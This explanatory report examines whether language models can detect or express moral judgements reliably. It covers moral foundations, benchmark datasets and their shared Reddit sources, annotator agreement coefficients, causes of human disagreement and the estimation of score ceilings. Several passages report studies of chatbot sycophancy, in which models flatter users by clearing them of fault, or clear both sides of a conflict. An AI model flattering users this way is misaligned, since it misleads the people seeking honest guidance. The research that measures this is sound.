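# Can language models express or detect moral judgements reliably, and what limits does human disagreement set?

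## What it means for a language model to express or detect a moral judgement

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large body of human writing, which is full of praise, blame, excuses and rules. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) defines a moral judgement broadly, as an evaluation of a behaviour or situation against norms or principles. Researchers use language models to detect such judgements in speeches and social media posts, and members of the public ask chatbots to make them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and classed roughly 38,000 (6%) as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

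Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she skipped a friend's birthday dinner because she was tired, said she was ill, and the friend found out. Did she wrong her friend? The chatbot replies that staying at home was fine but lying about it was not, and that she should apologise. Someone who thinks the model did well here could be claiming any of four things:

- The model detects moral content. It has picked out the lie, from everything else in the message, as something that bears on right and wrong.
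- Its reply carries a moral stance, meaning a view about right or wrong that a text states or takes for granted. Here the view is that one should not lie to a friend to get out of dinner.
- Its verdict, the final answer on whether the act was acceptable, matches what people say about the case.
- Its verdict is right. She did wrong her friend.

### Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next

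A model can discuss a quarrel sensibly and never say who was at fault. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) generated 690 messages in which a narrator describes a low-stakes conflict and asks for a judgement, and sent them to four models. None of the models refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its replies, but the other three more often offered insights about the conflict than an explicit verdict. (Another model classified the replies and agreed with human labels 87% of the time, so the figure is approximate.) Replies that offer insights without a verdict are decent evidence of detection. Some of them may also take a view for granted, for instance by assuming that an apology is due, but a reader has to look for that view in the reply and cannot infer it just because the model noticed a lie.

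A model can also take a clear stance that other people disagree with. On r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was at fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts in which the community had found the poster at fault. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Because every post in the set had the same community verdict, this figure is not an error rate for quarrels in general. A model that clears nearly everyone would do badly on these posts but very well on posts where the community had cleared the poster.

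Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested for that habit. They took 1,000 conflicts in which the community had cleared the author, paired each with a version told by the other party, and asked four chatbots for a bare verdict on both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both tellers in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface and in 43.0% through the consumer website. In those pairs, its verdict on the original post matched the community's, but it also cleared the opposing party, so the match is weak evidence of reliable judgement. A model with more options might have blamed nobody in some pairs, but the forum has a separate verdict for that and had not chosen it for these conflicts.

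Even perfect agreement would not establish the last claim. Klem and Peters caution that the forum's verdicts come from one online community and should not be treated as objective moral truth.

### Descriptive and normative claims

A descriptive claim is about what people judge to be right or wrong, such as "most users of the forum would say she wronged her friend". A normative claim is about what is right or wrong, such as "she wronged her friend". A poll can establish the descriptive claim, but inferring the normative claim from it requires an argument from moral principles or some reason to trust the people polled. Researchers dispute whether ordinary people's answers can ever stand in for moral truth.

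Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formally distinguish predicting people's moral judgements from applying a moral theory. Prediction means estimating P(*j* | *q*, *π*), the probability of each possible judgement *j* about a moral question *q* in a population *π*. Applying a moral theory *T* means producing a judgement together with a justification that validly derives it from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant features of the case. Success at either task does not show success at the other. A model could predict that 80% of people would blame the woman, yet have no valid argument for blaming her. It could also argue validly from a strict rule against lying to a verdict that most people reject. A valid derivation shows only what *T* implies, so the normative claim also requires that *T* be worth following.

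### Labels and moral foundations

Researchers need a record of people's judgements to test a model against them. An annotator reads an item and records a judgement about it, called a label, such as "wrong" or "appeals to fairness". The majority label is the label most of an item's annotators chose. The label distribution is the share of people who choose each possible label.

Clausen and colleagues reprint a post that shows how a majority label differs from a label distribution. A smoker saw a disabled homeless man in a wheelchair going from smoker to smoker, guessed that he wanted a cigarette, and walked down a flight of stairs to avoid him. Of 11 votes, 4 put the smoker at fault and 7 did not. The majority label is therefore "not at fault", and the label distribution is 64% "not at fault" and 36% "at fault". A model that predicts "not at fault" with complete confidence matches the majority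 label but misrepresents the distribution. To summarise how much annotators agree, researchers use an agreement coefficient, a single number that they usually correct for the agreement expected by chance.

Labels for moral content often come from moral foundations theory, a scheme in psychology that sorts moral concerns into five kinds. Liberty was added later as a sixth. The example sentences below are invented.

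| Foundation | Typical concern | Example text |
|---|---|---|
| Care | harm and suffering | "The boy was crying and they just filmed him." |
| Fairness | cheating and unequal treatment | "He did a tenth of the work and took half the money." |
| Loyalty | betrayal of one's own group | "You don't run down your teammates to a rival." |
| Authority | disrespect for rank or tradition | "Nobody should speak to a grandmother like that." |
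| Sanctity | degradation and impurity | "A graveyard is no place for a beer tent." |
| Liberty | domination by others | "My landlord has no business deciding who visits me." |

The scheme describes what people care about but not what they should do about it. Kierans and colleagues point out that two people can both care about harm and reach opposite verdicts, one by adding up the harm to everyone affected and the other by refusing to use a person as a mere means. The woman's message involves loyalty, and perhaps care, but we can't tell from those labels whether she owes an apology. Clausen and colleagues also report complaints that the choice of foundations is arbitrary and that the theory is centred on Europe and the United States.

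The abstract values a model endorses may not predict its judgements of concrete cases. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, describes an experiment in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a questionnaire about abstract values and a set of concrete violations, both based on moral foundations theory. The models' questionnaire answers explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in their concrete judgements, compared with 17% to 38% for humans. Both models are several generations old. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) tested a wider range of models and found that they relied on different foundations from one another and from a nationally representative human sample. These differences grew as the models became more capable.

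### How a model acquires moral content

A language model can express or detect a moral judgement without anyone writing a moral rule into the program. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Learning how people write about betrayal helps the model predict how a sentence about a betrayed friend continues.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of five moral foundations inside seven models that had only been pretrained. For each foundation, they fed a model short scenarios, recorded the numbers it computed internally, and subtracted the average for a contrasting set of scenarios. The difference gave a direction in the model's internal space. They then measured how far Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation lay along the matching direction. In all 35 combinations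 of model and foundation, the labelled posts tended to score higher than a comparison set, though sometimes only slightly. The chance that a random labelled post outscored a random comparison post was above 55% in every combination, where 50% would mean no separation. Pushing a model's internal numbers along one of these directions also moved its answers to a moral questionnaire the expected way in 68 of 70 cases, which included seven further models that had been trained beyond pretraining. These results show that pretraining on text alone supplies some of what detection needs, but they give little evidence about whether a model's verdicts match people's.

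Post-training then turns the raw predictor into a chatbot, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies. In preference optimisation, annotators mark which of two replies they prefer, and developers train the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. They often use a reward model, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes as a network that approximates human preferences by turning a text into a single number.

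Fine-tuning and preference optimisation can both shift a model's stances without anyone intending it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two popular datasets and asked it about immigration. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the average probability of a neutral stance rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, that probability barely changed, while the probability of a stance supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Preference optimisation on standard data then changed little, because the preferred and rejected replies tended to express the same values. When the researchers built pairs that differed in values, preference optimisation could also shift the model's stances.

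In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from two social groups, mixed in fixed proportions from 0% to 100%. On questions covered in training, the models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the data warranted, and letting them reason before answering reduced this excess. The questions asked about opinions in general, and only some were moral. If the same holds for moral questions, a model can give the majority's verdict and still understate how many people disagree.

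People's preferences have another bias that matters for the woman and her friend. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated replies that took their side about 9% higher in quality than those that didn't. If the annotators who supply preference data have the same bias, training on their choices rewards a chatbot for telling users they were in the right. Pretraining also influences reward models in ways that preference data doesn't fully remove. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models to the pretrained models they were built on, and reports that more preference data narrows those differences.

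### Where the test data come from

Most evidence about models' verdicts comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled items that researchers use to score different models. Clausen and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets for assessing moral judgement, leaving out those that only sort text by moral foundation. They examined where each dataset's scenarios (the situations to be judged) and labels came from, and found four kinds of source: material collected from the web, scholars, laypeople (paid crowdworkers or survey respondents), and language models generating synthetic data. Most datasets combine several of these sources.

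By the survey's count, 18 of the 45 datasets stand on their own. The other 27 belong to families in which one dataset copies another or uses it as a pattern, and most of these go back to three ancestors:

- ETHICS consists of short scenarios on justice, duty, virtue, utility and everyday morality. Crowdworkers in North America and Great Britain wrote most of it, and Reddit supplied some of the rest.
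- Scruples takes its anecdotes and votes from Reddit, including the post about the smoker, and adds crowdworkers' choices between pairs of actions.
- Social Chemistry 101 takes situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of crowdsourced stories. Crowdworkers then wrote rules of thumb about them, such as that it is wrong to mock a partner's eating habits.

Eighteen of the 45 datasets contain Reddit material. The survey describes Reddit's users as mainly young men in North America, and crowdworkers as often young, liberal and North American. A model that matches these labels therefore matches the moral judgements of a rather narrow section of the public.

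Later tests also inherit faults from the datasets they reuse. One item in the utilitarian part of ETHICS has the model decide whether a clear view from a roof is more pleasant than a cloudy one, which Clausen and colleagues reasonably regard as closer to personal preference than to ethics. MMLU, a widely used general test of knowledge, includes items from ETHICS. OpenAI had MMLU translated into other languages as MMMLU, and a later multilingual test, Global-MMLU, took 10 of its 14 human-translated languages from MMMLU. The French items are still about ordinary moral standards in the United States in 2020. In one of them, the narrator turns up the radio to be as loud as the neighbour, but in the German version the narrator does it to keep the neighbour awake. French and German scores on that item therefore measure different things, and neither measures moral standards in France or Germany.

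Shared source data matters most when someone combines results from several benchmarks. Suppose a model does well on ten benchmarks whose scores have equally large errors, with a correlation of *ρ* between the errors in any two. The average of *n* such scores carries as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With *n* = 10 and an illustrative *ρ* of 0.8, that comes to about 1.2, so ten good results would be little more evidence than one. A model whose training data included the original Reddit posts would have an advantage on every benchmark that reuses them.

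Datasets with separate origins can still draw on the same group of people. UniMoral, one of the 18 datasets outside the families, also takes scenarios from Reddit, although it has annotators for each of its languages. WorldValuesBench is further removed, because its labels come from the World Values Survey, whose samples are meant to represent whole populations. Good results on both ETHICS and WorldValuesBench are therefore more independent evidence than good results on both ETHICS and MMLU's moral scenarios.

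## Collecting human moral judgements and measuring how far they agree

Before testing any model, the makers of a moral dataset choose who annotates, how many people read each item, what instructions they follow, and whether to keep each person's vote. Every label depends on these choices. In *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (2020), Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues explain all four for 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy.

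Their 13 annotators were undergraduate research assistants at the University of Southern California who attended repeated training sessions on moral foundations theory. Ten placed themselves on the liberal side of politics and two on the conservative side. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 1.46 for purity (also called sanctity). So the people judging whether tweets appealed to purity mostly gave it little weight themselves.

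At least three of the students labelled each tweet. Three labels are usually enough to identify the majority view when most people agree, but not when opinion is closely divided. If 60% of all possible annotators would call an act wrong, a random panel of three will have a majority for "not wrong" about 35% of the time. A panel of 50 would estimate the 60% with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, but panels that large are rare. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), only 400 of the 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101 had 50 annotators. Most had only one, which makes it impossible to measure disagreement about them.

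For each tweet, the students decided whether it had moral content, chose the foundation it fitted best, and then added any others. Their instructions told them to rely on explicit signals and to guess at the writer's intentions only on strong grounds. They were also warned against reading too literally, with the example of someone who threatens to murder a dog because it is too cute. Hoover and colleagues had found that annotators agreed well enough on whether a foundation was present but much less on which one was dominant, so they advise other researchers to record only presence or absence.

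"Majority" can mean different things, and a dataset that keeps individual votes lets researchers apply a stricter definition than its creators used. Hoover and colleagues counted a label as the majority label if at least half of the annotators chose it, so two votes out of four were enough. In the election tweets, panels with an even number of annotators produced 2,979 majority labels, and 61% of those had exactly half the votes.

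*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rule for combining judgements can change a result. It tests whether language models help professionals, such as notaries and nurses, to breach their own codes of ethics. Three specialists judged each of 660 model answers to legitimate requests, and an adjudicator resolved the cases they left unsettled. The share of answers judged to breach the code was 13.6% by the adjudicated labels, 18.9% if the majority of the three decided and the adjudicator only broke ties, and 21.3% if every vote counted separately.

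### Agreement coefficients

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers take the share of matching pairs for each item and average it over the items. Raw agreement can be high by luck, especially if nearly every item deserves the same label, so most coefficients compare it with the agreement expected by chance. If *A* is raw agreement and *E* is expected agreement, the usual form is

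*κ* = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than expected, and negative for anything worse. The common coefficients differ mainly in how they define *E*:

- Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. It takes how often each of them uses each label and works out how often they would match if they labelled independently.
- Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels, whose members may change from item to item. It uses the label frequencies of all annotators pooled together.
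- PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, ignores the frequencies and sets *E* to what annotators would reach by picking labels evenly at random. For two labels *E* is one half, so PABAK is twice raw agreement minus one.
- Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It copes with missing votes, and on an ordered scale it can count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a distant one.
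- Gwet's AC1, which Anichkov and colleagues chose for their study, uses a formula in which *E* shrinks as one label becomes more dominant.

These measures give very different values when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators read 100 texts and record whether each appeals to sanctity. Both say "no" to 94 texts. Of the other 6, the first annotator says "yes" to only 3, and the second says "yes" to only the other 3. Raw agreement is 0.94. Each annotator says "no" 97% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418, and Cohen's kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03. PABAK is 2 × 0.94 − 1 = 0.88. The table compares this case with two others in which the annotators also disagree on 6 texts.

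| Case (6 of 100 texts split, three each way) | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared "yes" | 0 | 94 | 0.94 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| One shared "yes" | 1 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| "Yes" and "no" equally common | 47 | 47 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A single text moves kappa from −0.03 to 0.22, so a low kappa on a rare label is weak evidence that the annotators were careless. But PABAK hides the fact that, in the first case, the annotators never agreed that a text appealed to sanctity. Their 94 shared "no" answers don't help anyone who wants to find such texts. The most informative figure for that purpose is how often one annotator's "yes" matched the other's.

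This happened in TenetBench, where the specialists also rated how plausible each request was for the profession and gave the same answer in 98.2% of their ratings. Kappa fell to 0.000, although even the pair who agreed least had a raw agreement of 0.949. The plausibility scale measures the quality of the test items and involves no moral judgement. The labels for whether an answer breached the code varied more. For those labels, AC1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 between pairs of annotators, and all three annotators agreed on 75% of the items.

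Hoover and colleagues report both Fleiss' kappa and PABAK for their tweets, and the two can rank the same annotations in opposite orders. The students' agreement about care was higher for tweets from a hate-speech collection than for Black Lives Matter tweets when measured by PABAK (0.97 against 0.82), but lower when measured by kappa (0.10 against 0.42). Care was the majority label for only 11 of the 4,961 tweets from the hate-speech collection, compared with 321 of the 5,257 Black Lives Matter tweets. An agreement coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how common the label was.

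### Three corpora of moral foundations

Much of the evidence on detecting moral content comes from the Twitter corpus, a Reddit corpus and a news corpus. The Reddit corpus holds comments from 12 subreddits, and at least three annotators from a trained group of five or six labelled each comment. Its label set splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and includes a "thin morality" label for weak signals that fit no foundation. For the news corpus, 654 crowdworkers instead highlighted passages in about 8,000 documents.

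Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, merged each virtue with its matching vice (care with harm, for instance) and the two kinds of fairness with each other, then calculated PABAK for all three.

| Corpus | Any moral content | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Reddit | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
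| News | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Because these are yes-or-no labels, adding one to PABAK and halving the result gives the rate at which two annotators agreed. They agreed about care roughly 86% of the time on Twitter, 84% on Reddit and 67% in the news corpus. On whether a text had any moral content, they agreed only 67% of the time on Twitter and 69% on Reddit.

People agree less about whether a text is moral than about which foundation it expresses, mostly because any one foundation is absent from most texts. Hoover and colleagues deliberately picked tweets with a lot of moral vocabulary, but only about 7% had care as a majority label and 10% had harm. On most tweets, annotators could agree about care by both leaving it out. About 47% of the tweets had "non-moral" as a majority label, so the question of whether there was any moral content was close to evenly balanced and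 gave annotators few easy matches. The 0.34 is probably a better guide to how hard the task is than the 0.71.

The news corpus's perfect score for "any" is an artefact of recording only positive labels. When crowdworkers highlighted a passage, they recorded a "yes" for some moral foundation. They left no record if they read the passage and saw nothing moral in it, so we cannot tell whether they judged it that way or overlooked it. Every recorded vote is therefore a "yes" to "any moral content", which makes raw agreement 1 and PABAK 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. Skorski and Landowska call the category inherently unreliable for this reason.

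The news corpus's figures for single foundations also overstate how far the crowdworkers agreed. If each recorded vote named just one of the five foundations, picked at random, two votes would match on whether care is present with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, which is a PABAK of 0.36. The actual figures range from 0.33 to 0.44, so if most votes did name a single foundation, the crowdworkers barely beat chance at agreeing which one a passage expressed. Skorski and Landowska count 73,001 annotations on 54,867 passages, so at least two thirds of the passages had only one annotation and can't be used to measure agreement.

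### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement comes from slips, such as clicking the wrong box or missing half a sentence. Researchers often handle slips with a statistical model. Skorski and Landowska fitted one that assumes each text has one true answer for each moral foundation and each annotator has a personal rate of misses and false alarms. It estimates all of these from the pattern of votes. On this estimate, the average annotator missed 53% of the texts that expressed a foundation and wrongly flagged 10% of those that didn't. Few trained people are that careless. Because the model allows only one true answer, it counts a consistent minority reading as errors even when sensible people could read the text in two ways. Asking the same person about the same item some weeks later is a better way to identify slips, because people are unlikely to repeat a slip but will probably repeat a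 considered view. Attention checks and a second look at odd votes can remove most slips.

Vague instructions make even careful annotators disagree. If a guide doesn't specify whether hurt feelings count as harm, two annotators can follow it faithfully and label the same tweet differently. The "thin morality" label in the Reddit corpus fills one such gap. Without it, an annotator who senses a faint moral tone would have to force the text into a moral foundation or call it non-moral.

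It is less clear how much stricter guidelines reduce disagreement. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models in the annotation*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) studied the Twitter and Reddit corpora together with about 9,000 arguments that other annotators had labelled for human values such as politeness and honesty. They scored each text's disagreement from 0, where everyone agrees on every label, to 1, where every label splits the annotators evenly. Properties of the text, such as its length, readability, emotion and irony, explained about 18% of the variation in this score on Twitter, 10% on Reddit and 3% for the arguments. The guidelines for the arguments were the most prescriptive, and Falk and Lapesa suggest this as one reason for the low figure. But the arguments had also passed a quality filter and used vague language less often, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of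 the guidelines. With three or four votes per tweet, much of the variation on Twitter comes from chance in which annotators labelled each tweet, so the unexplained 82% need not reflect differences in values.

Clearer instructions can also suppress real disagreement. Hoover and colleagues let their student annotators discuss disagreements and change labels early on, but told them not to adopt shortcuts that would raise agreement by overriding their own judgement. They argue that low agreement among trained annotators may mean that the link between a text and a moral foundation is weak or holds only in some settings, and drilling annotators until they agree would hide this.

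Missing context is a separate problem, because even a perfect annotation guide can't supply facts about the writer. Hoover and colleagues imagine a message that calls everything going on with abortion reprehensible. A secular liberal who wrote it would probably be complaining about women's rights, which suggests the label fairness, while a conservative Christian would probably be objecting to abortion itself, which suggests purity. An annotator who sees only the message has to guess. Showing annotators the rest of the conversation or the writer's other posts would settle some of these cases, but not those where the writer is unclear too.

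But more text doesn't always help annotators agree. Falk and Lapesa found that complexity was the strongest predictor of disagreement, and that annotators disagreed more about texts with more sentences. A longer text supplies context but also gives people more to disagree about. Annotators disagreed more about ironic texts in both the Twitter and Reddit corpora, and less about texts that told stories. They agreed more about tweets that named people or places, but less about Reddit texts that did. Falk and Lapesa suggest that a name often dominates a short tweet and makes its moral point obvious.

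People who hold the same opinion can also report it differently because they use a scale differently. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* had 50 annotators estimate how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb, using five options: under 1%, 5–25%, 50%, 75–90% and over 90%. Someone who thinks 60% would agree has no matching option and could reasonably choose either 50% or 75–90%. The paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032 for these annotators, which is no better than chance. This doesn't show that Americans have no shared morals, because the question was about other people's opinions and because alpha, like kappa, can be low despite high agreement when most labels fall in one category.

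Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, reprint five annotators' answers to the rule that it is okay to have an abortion. Three called it controversial, one called it a common belief, and one chose the option that people occasionally think this. These answers describe how many people share the belief, so all five annotators might hold the same view of abortion. In a politeness dataset the paper also discusses, annotators gave one request scores as far apart as 5 and 13 on a 25-point scale, but they were unanimous once the researchers reduced the scale to "polite" and "impolite". Fewer options, or worked examples for each point on the scale, can remove much of this kind of disagreement.

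### Different people, different values

Some disagreement would remain even with careful annotators, a clear guide, full context and a good scale. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) discuss an argument from the same collection that Falk and Lapesa used, which favours a multi-party political system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked the argument to universalism, the value of concern for everyone, and another linked it to achievement and personal security. Neither is plainly mistaken. Homayounirad and colleagues appeal to value pluralism, the view that there are several genuine values which people may reasonably rank differently. If this view is right, better annotation procedures should record such disagreement rather than try to remove it.

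There is limited evidence on which groups disagree. The clearest political result that Wan and colleagues cite concerns toxicity, a related judgement about whether language is offensive or harmful. Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators and those who scored higher on racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Political differences may well affect moral labels too. Hoover and colleagues expected this, and published their annotators' politics and questionnaire scores so that others could check. But only two of the 13 annotators leaned conservative, far too few to show how conservatives in general would label the tweets.

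Using crowdworkers increases the number of annotators but does not make them much more varied. Wan and colleagues report that the annotators of the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of social media posts labelled for offensiveness, were 82% white, 63% liberal and 20% conservative. The annotators of Social Chemistry 101 were 89% white, and all lived in the United States. Agreement within such a group may be high only because people who would have disagreed were not included.

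Wan and colleagues also tested whether knowing annotators' personal details, such as age, ethnicity and gender, helps predict disagreement. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to estimate what share of annotators would depart from the most common answer. On the offensiveness posts, the average squared error was 0.086 when the model saw only the text and 0.033 when it also saw the details of one annotator at a time. On Social Chemistry 101, the error fell from 0.056 to 0.009.

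Another of Wan and colleagues' results weakens this evidence that demographics matter. When they gave the model the details of all of a text's annotators at once, the error on the offensiveness posts didn't improve, and on Social Chemistry 101 it rose to at least 0.065. The full list includes each annotator's details, so it should also have helped if demographics were driving the improvement. The researchers point out that the one-at-a-time format also repeats each text once per annotator, which gives the model more examples to learn from. That may explain much of the gain.

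### Predicting which items will divide people

If researchers could predict which items will divide people, they could collect more votes on those and fewer on the rest. Homayounirad and colleagues tried to make such predictions for eight common values, using the four annotators, out of 39, who had labelled the most arguments in common. They counted an argument as subjective for a value if at least one of the four disagreed with the others. Predicting each annotator's label and checking whether the predictions differed did worse than random guessing, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.25 to 0.36 against 0.51 for chance. Training a model directly on whether the annotators had disagreed worked much better, and the best version, based on Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.80.

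Wan and colleagues had less success with moral material. When their model had to make a yes-or-no prediction of disagreement from the text alone, it flagged none of the contested items in Social Chemistry 101 or the Scruples pairs of actions. It did better at predicting the degree of disagreement, with F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.34. The two studies used different models and definitions of disagreement, so the gap between their results doesn't show that disagreement about moral rules is inherently harder to predict than disagreement about values in arguments. It may also be easier to predict when four particular people will disagree than when a changing group of people will.

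Both groups of researchers suggest using such predictions to decide where to collect more votes. Wan and colleagues propose one or two annotators for items with low predicted disagreement and five or more for those with high predicted disagreement. This would save money, but a model can learn only from disagreements among its annotators. If nearly all of them were white, liberal or American, it may predict agreement on an item that would divide a broader public, and the researchers would then collect the fewest votes on that item.

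## Working out the best score that human disagreement allows

When annotators disagree about an item, no single answer can match all of them, so even a perfect predictor loses points. The ceiling is the best expected score on a test. Researchers calculate it as the expected score of an oracle, a hypothetical predictor that knows every item's true label distribution but not how any particular annotator voted. A model's score of 75% is poor if the ceiling is 98%, but close to the best possible if the ceiling is 76%.

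### A question with two answers

Suppose a share *p* of people, more than half, say that the woman who lied about the birthday dinner wronged her friend. The oracle does best by always giving the majority answer, which matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability *p*.

Now replace the oracle with a second randomly chosen person, who simply says what they think. The two people match if both choose the popular answer, which has probability *p*², or if both choose the other one, which has probability (1 − *p*)². The oracle's lead over the person is therefore

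*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*).

The oracle's lead over the person is positive whenever *p* is between 0.5 and 1. It is largest at *p* = 0.75, where the oracle matches 75% of the time and the person 62.5%. The lead is zero when everyone agrees, because both always match, and when opinion is evenly split, because both match half the time.

| Share choosing the popular answer | Oracle matches a random annotator | Another person matches a random annotator |
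|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.905 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.580 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| Average | 0.733 | 0.663 |

On these three questions, a model that always gave the popular answer would beat the average person by 7 percentage points without better moral insight. People lose points whenever they sincerely hold a minority view. They are also reporting their own opinions, while the model is predicting other people's. Someone who tried to guess the popular answer might do as well as the model. If a model outscores people on a moral benchmark, that is evidence that it predicts their answers well, but very little evidence that it judges better than they do.

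### The ceiling depends on the target

Most benchmarks compare a model with the majority label, which changes the ceiling. If three random annotators vote, the popular answer wins with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). This is 0.993, 0.784 and 0.575 for the three questions, so the oracle averages 0.784. With 101 voters, the oracle's average rises to about 0.95, although the answer that 55% of people favour still loses about 16% of the time. With a very large crowd, the popular answer almost always wins.

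| Target | Oracle | A person who is not on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| One random annotator | 0.733 | 0.663 |
| Majority of three annotators | 0.784 | 0.688 |
| Majority of a very large crowd | approaches 1 | 0.733 |

The questions and the people are the same in every row. A model that scores 0.78 has done as well as can be expected against three votes, but could improve a lot against a large crowd. A ceiling near 1 doesn't show that people agree, since 45% of them may still reject the majority label on one of the questions.

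The majority label must exclude the vote of the person being scored. A member of a panel of three disagrees with its majority only if the other two both vote the other way, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). On these questions, a panel member would therefore match the majority 83% of the time. That is better than the oracle, but only because the member's own vote helped to decide the label.

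A model can beat the ceiling by luck, because the ceiling is an expected score. On 300 questions with this mix of disagreement, the oracle's score against single votes would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If a model beats the ceiling by much more than that, its training data probably included the votes, or the researchers have underestimated the ceiling.

### How Scruples estimates the ceiling

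Nobody knows *p*, so researchers must estimate the ceiling from a limited number of votes. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, developed a method for this along with their dataset. They collected 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmITheAsshole and 626,714 judgements from the comments. Each judgement gives one of five verdicts: the anecdote's author was wrong (29.8% of votes in the development set), the other party was wrong (54.4%), everybody was wrong (4.8%), nobody was wrong (8.9%), or the voter needed more information (2.1%).

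The median anecdote has eight votes, too few to reveal its true label distribution. In one, the author shut the door on a salesperson before he could begin his pitch, and all seven voters blamed the salesperson. If researchers took the votes at face value, they would conclude that nobody at all would blame the author, and anecdotes like this would push the estimated ceiling too high. The method, called BEST (short for Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus), allows for this uncertainty:

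1. Treat the votes on each item as independent draws from the item's true label distribution. The vote counts then follow a multinomial distribution.
2. Assume that the true label distributions of all the items come from one Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about shares that add up to 1. It has one parameter per label, written together as *α*. Choose the *α* that makes the votes in the dataset most probable.
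3. Update this for each item by adding its vote counts to *α*. The result is a Dirichlet distribution over the label distributions that the item might really have.
4. Draw one possible label distribution for every item, have the oracle predict from those, and score its predictions against the recorded labels.
5. Repeat this 2,000 to 10,000 times and average the scores.

The smoker who took the stairs to avoid a homeless man received 4 votes for "at fault" and 7 for "not at fault". A simplified example uses only those two labels and sets *α* to (1, 1), which treats every possible split of opinion as equally likely before the votes are counted. Adding the votes changes the parameters to (5, 8). In about 81% of draws from the updated distribution, most people find the smoker not at fault and the oracle matches the recorded majority label, while in the other 19% most people blame the smoker and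 the oracle is wrong. This item therefore adds 0.81 to the oracle's expected number of correct answers. The salesperson item, where all seven votes agreed, would add 0.996.

Lourie and colleagues checked BEST on simulated votes, for which they could calculate the oracle's true score. When the simulated votes imitated the anecdotes, the estimate was off by 0.1% for accuracy and 0.6% for F1. With only three votes per item, the errors were 1.1% and 3.1%. When they broke the assumption in step 2 by drawing the true label distributions from a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, the errors were 1.1% and 0.8%. BEST therefore works well even with small panels, provided that its other assumptions hold.

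The riskiest assumption is that voters judge independently. Forum users can read other people's comments before posting their own. If some of them copy the majority, the votes will be more lopsided than people's separate opinions, and BEST will overestimate how well anyone could predict those opinions. The method also assumes that the number of votes is unrelated to the labels, which would be false if outrageous stories attracted more comments.

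### People, models and the ceiling on Scruples

For the second, simpler part of the dataset, Lourie and colleagues took short descriptions of actions from the anecdotes' titles, paired them at random, and had crowdworkers choose the less ethical action in each of 10,000 pairs. In one pair, all five crowdworkers thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

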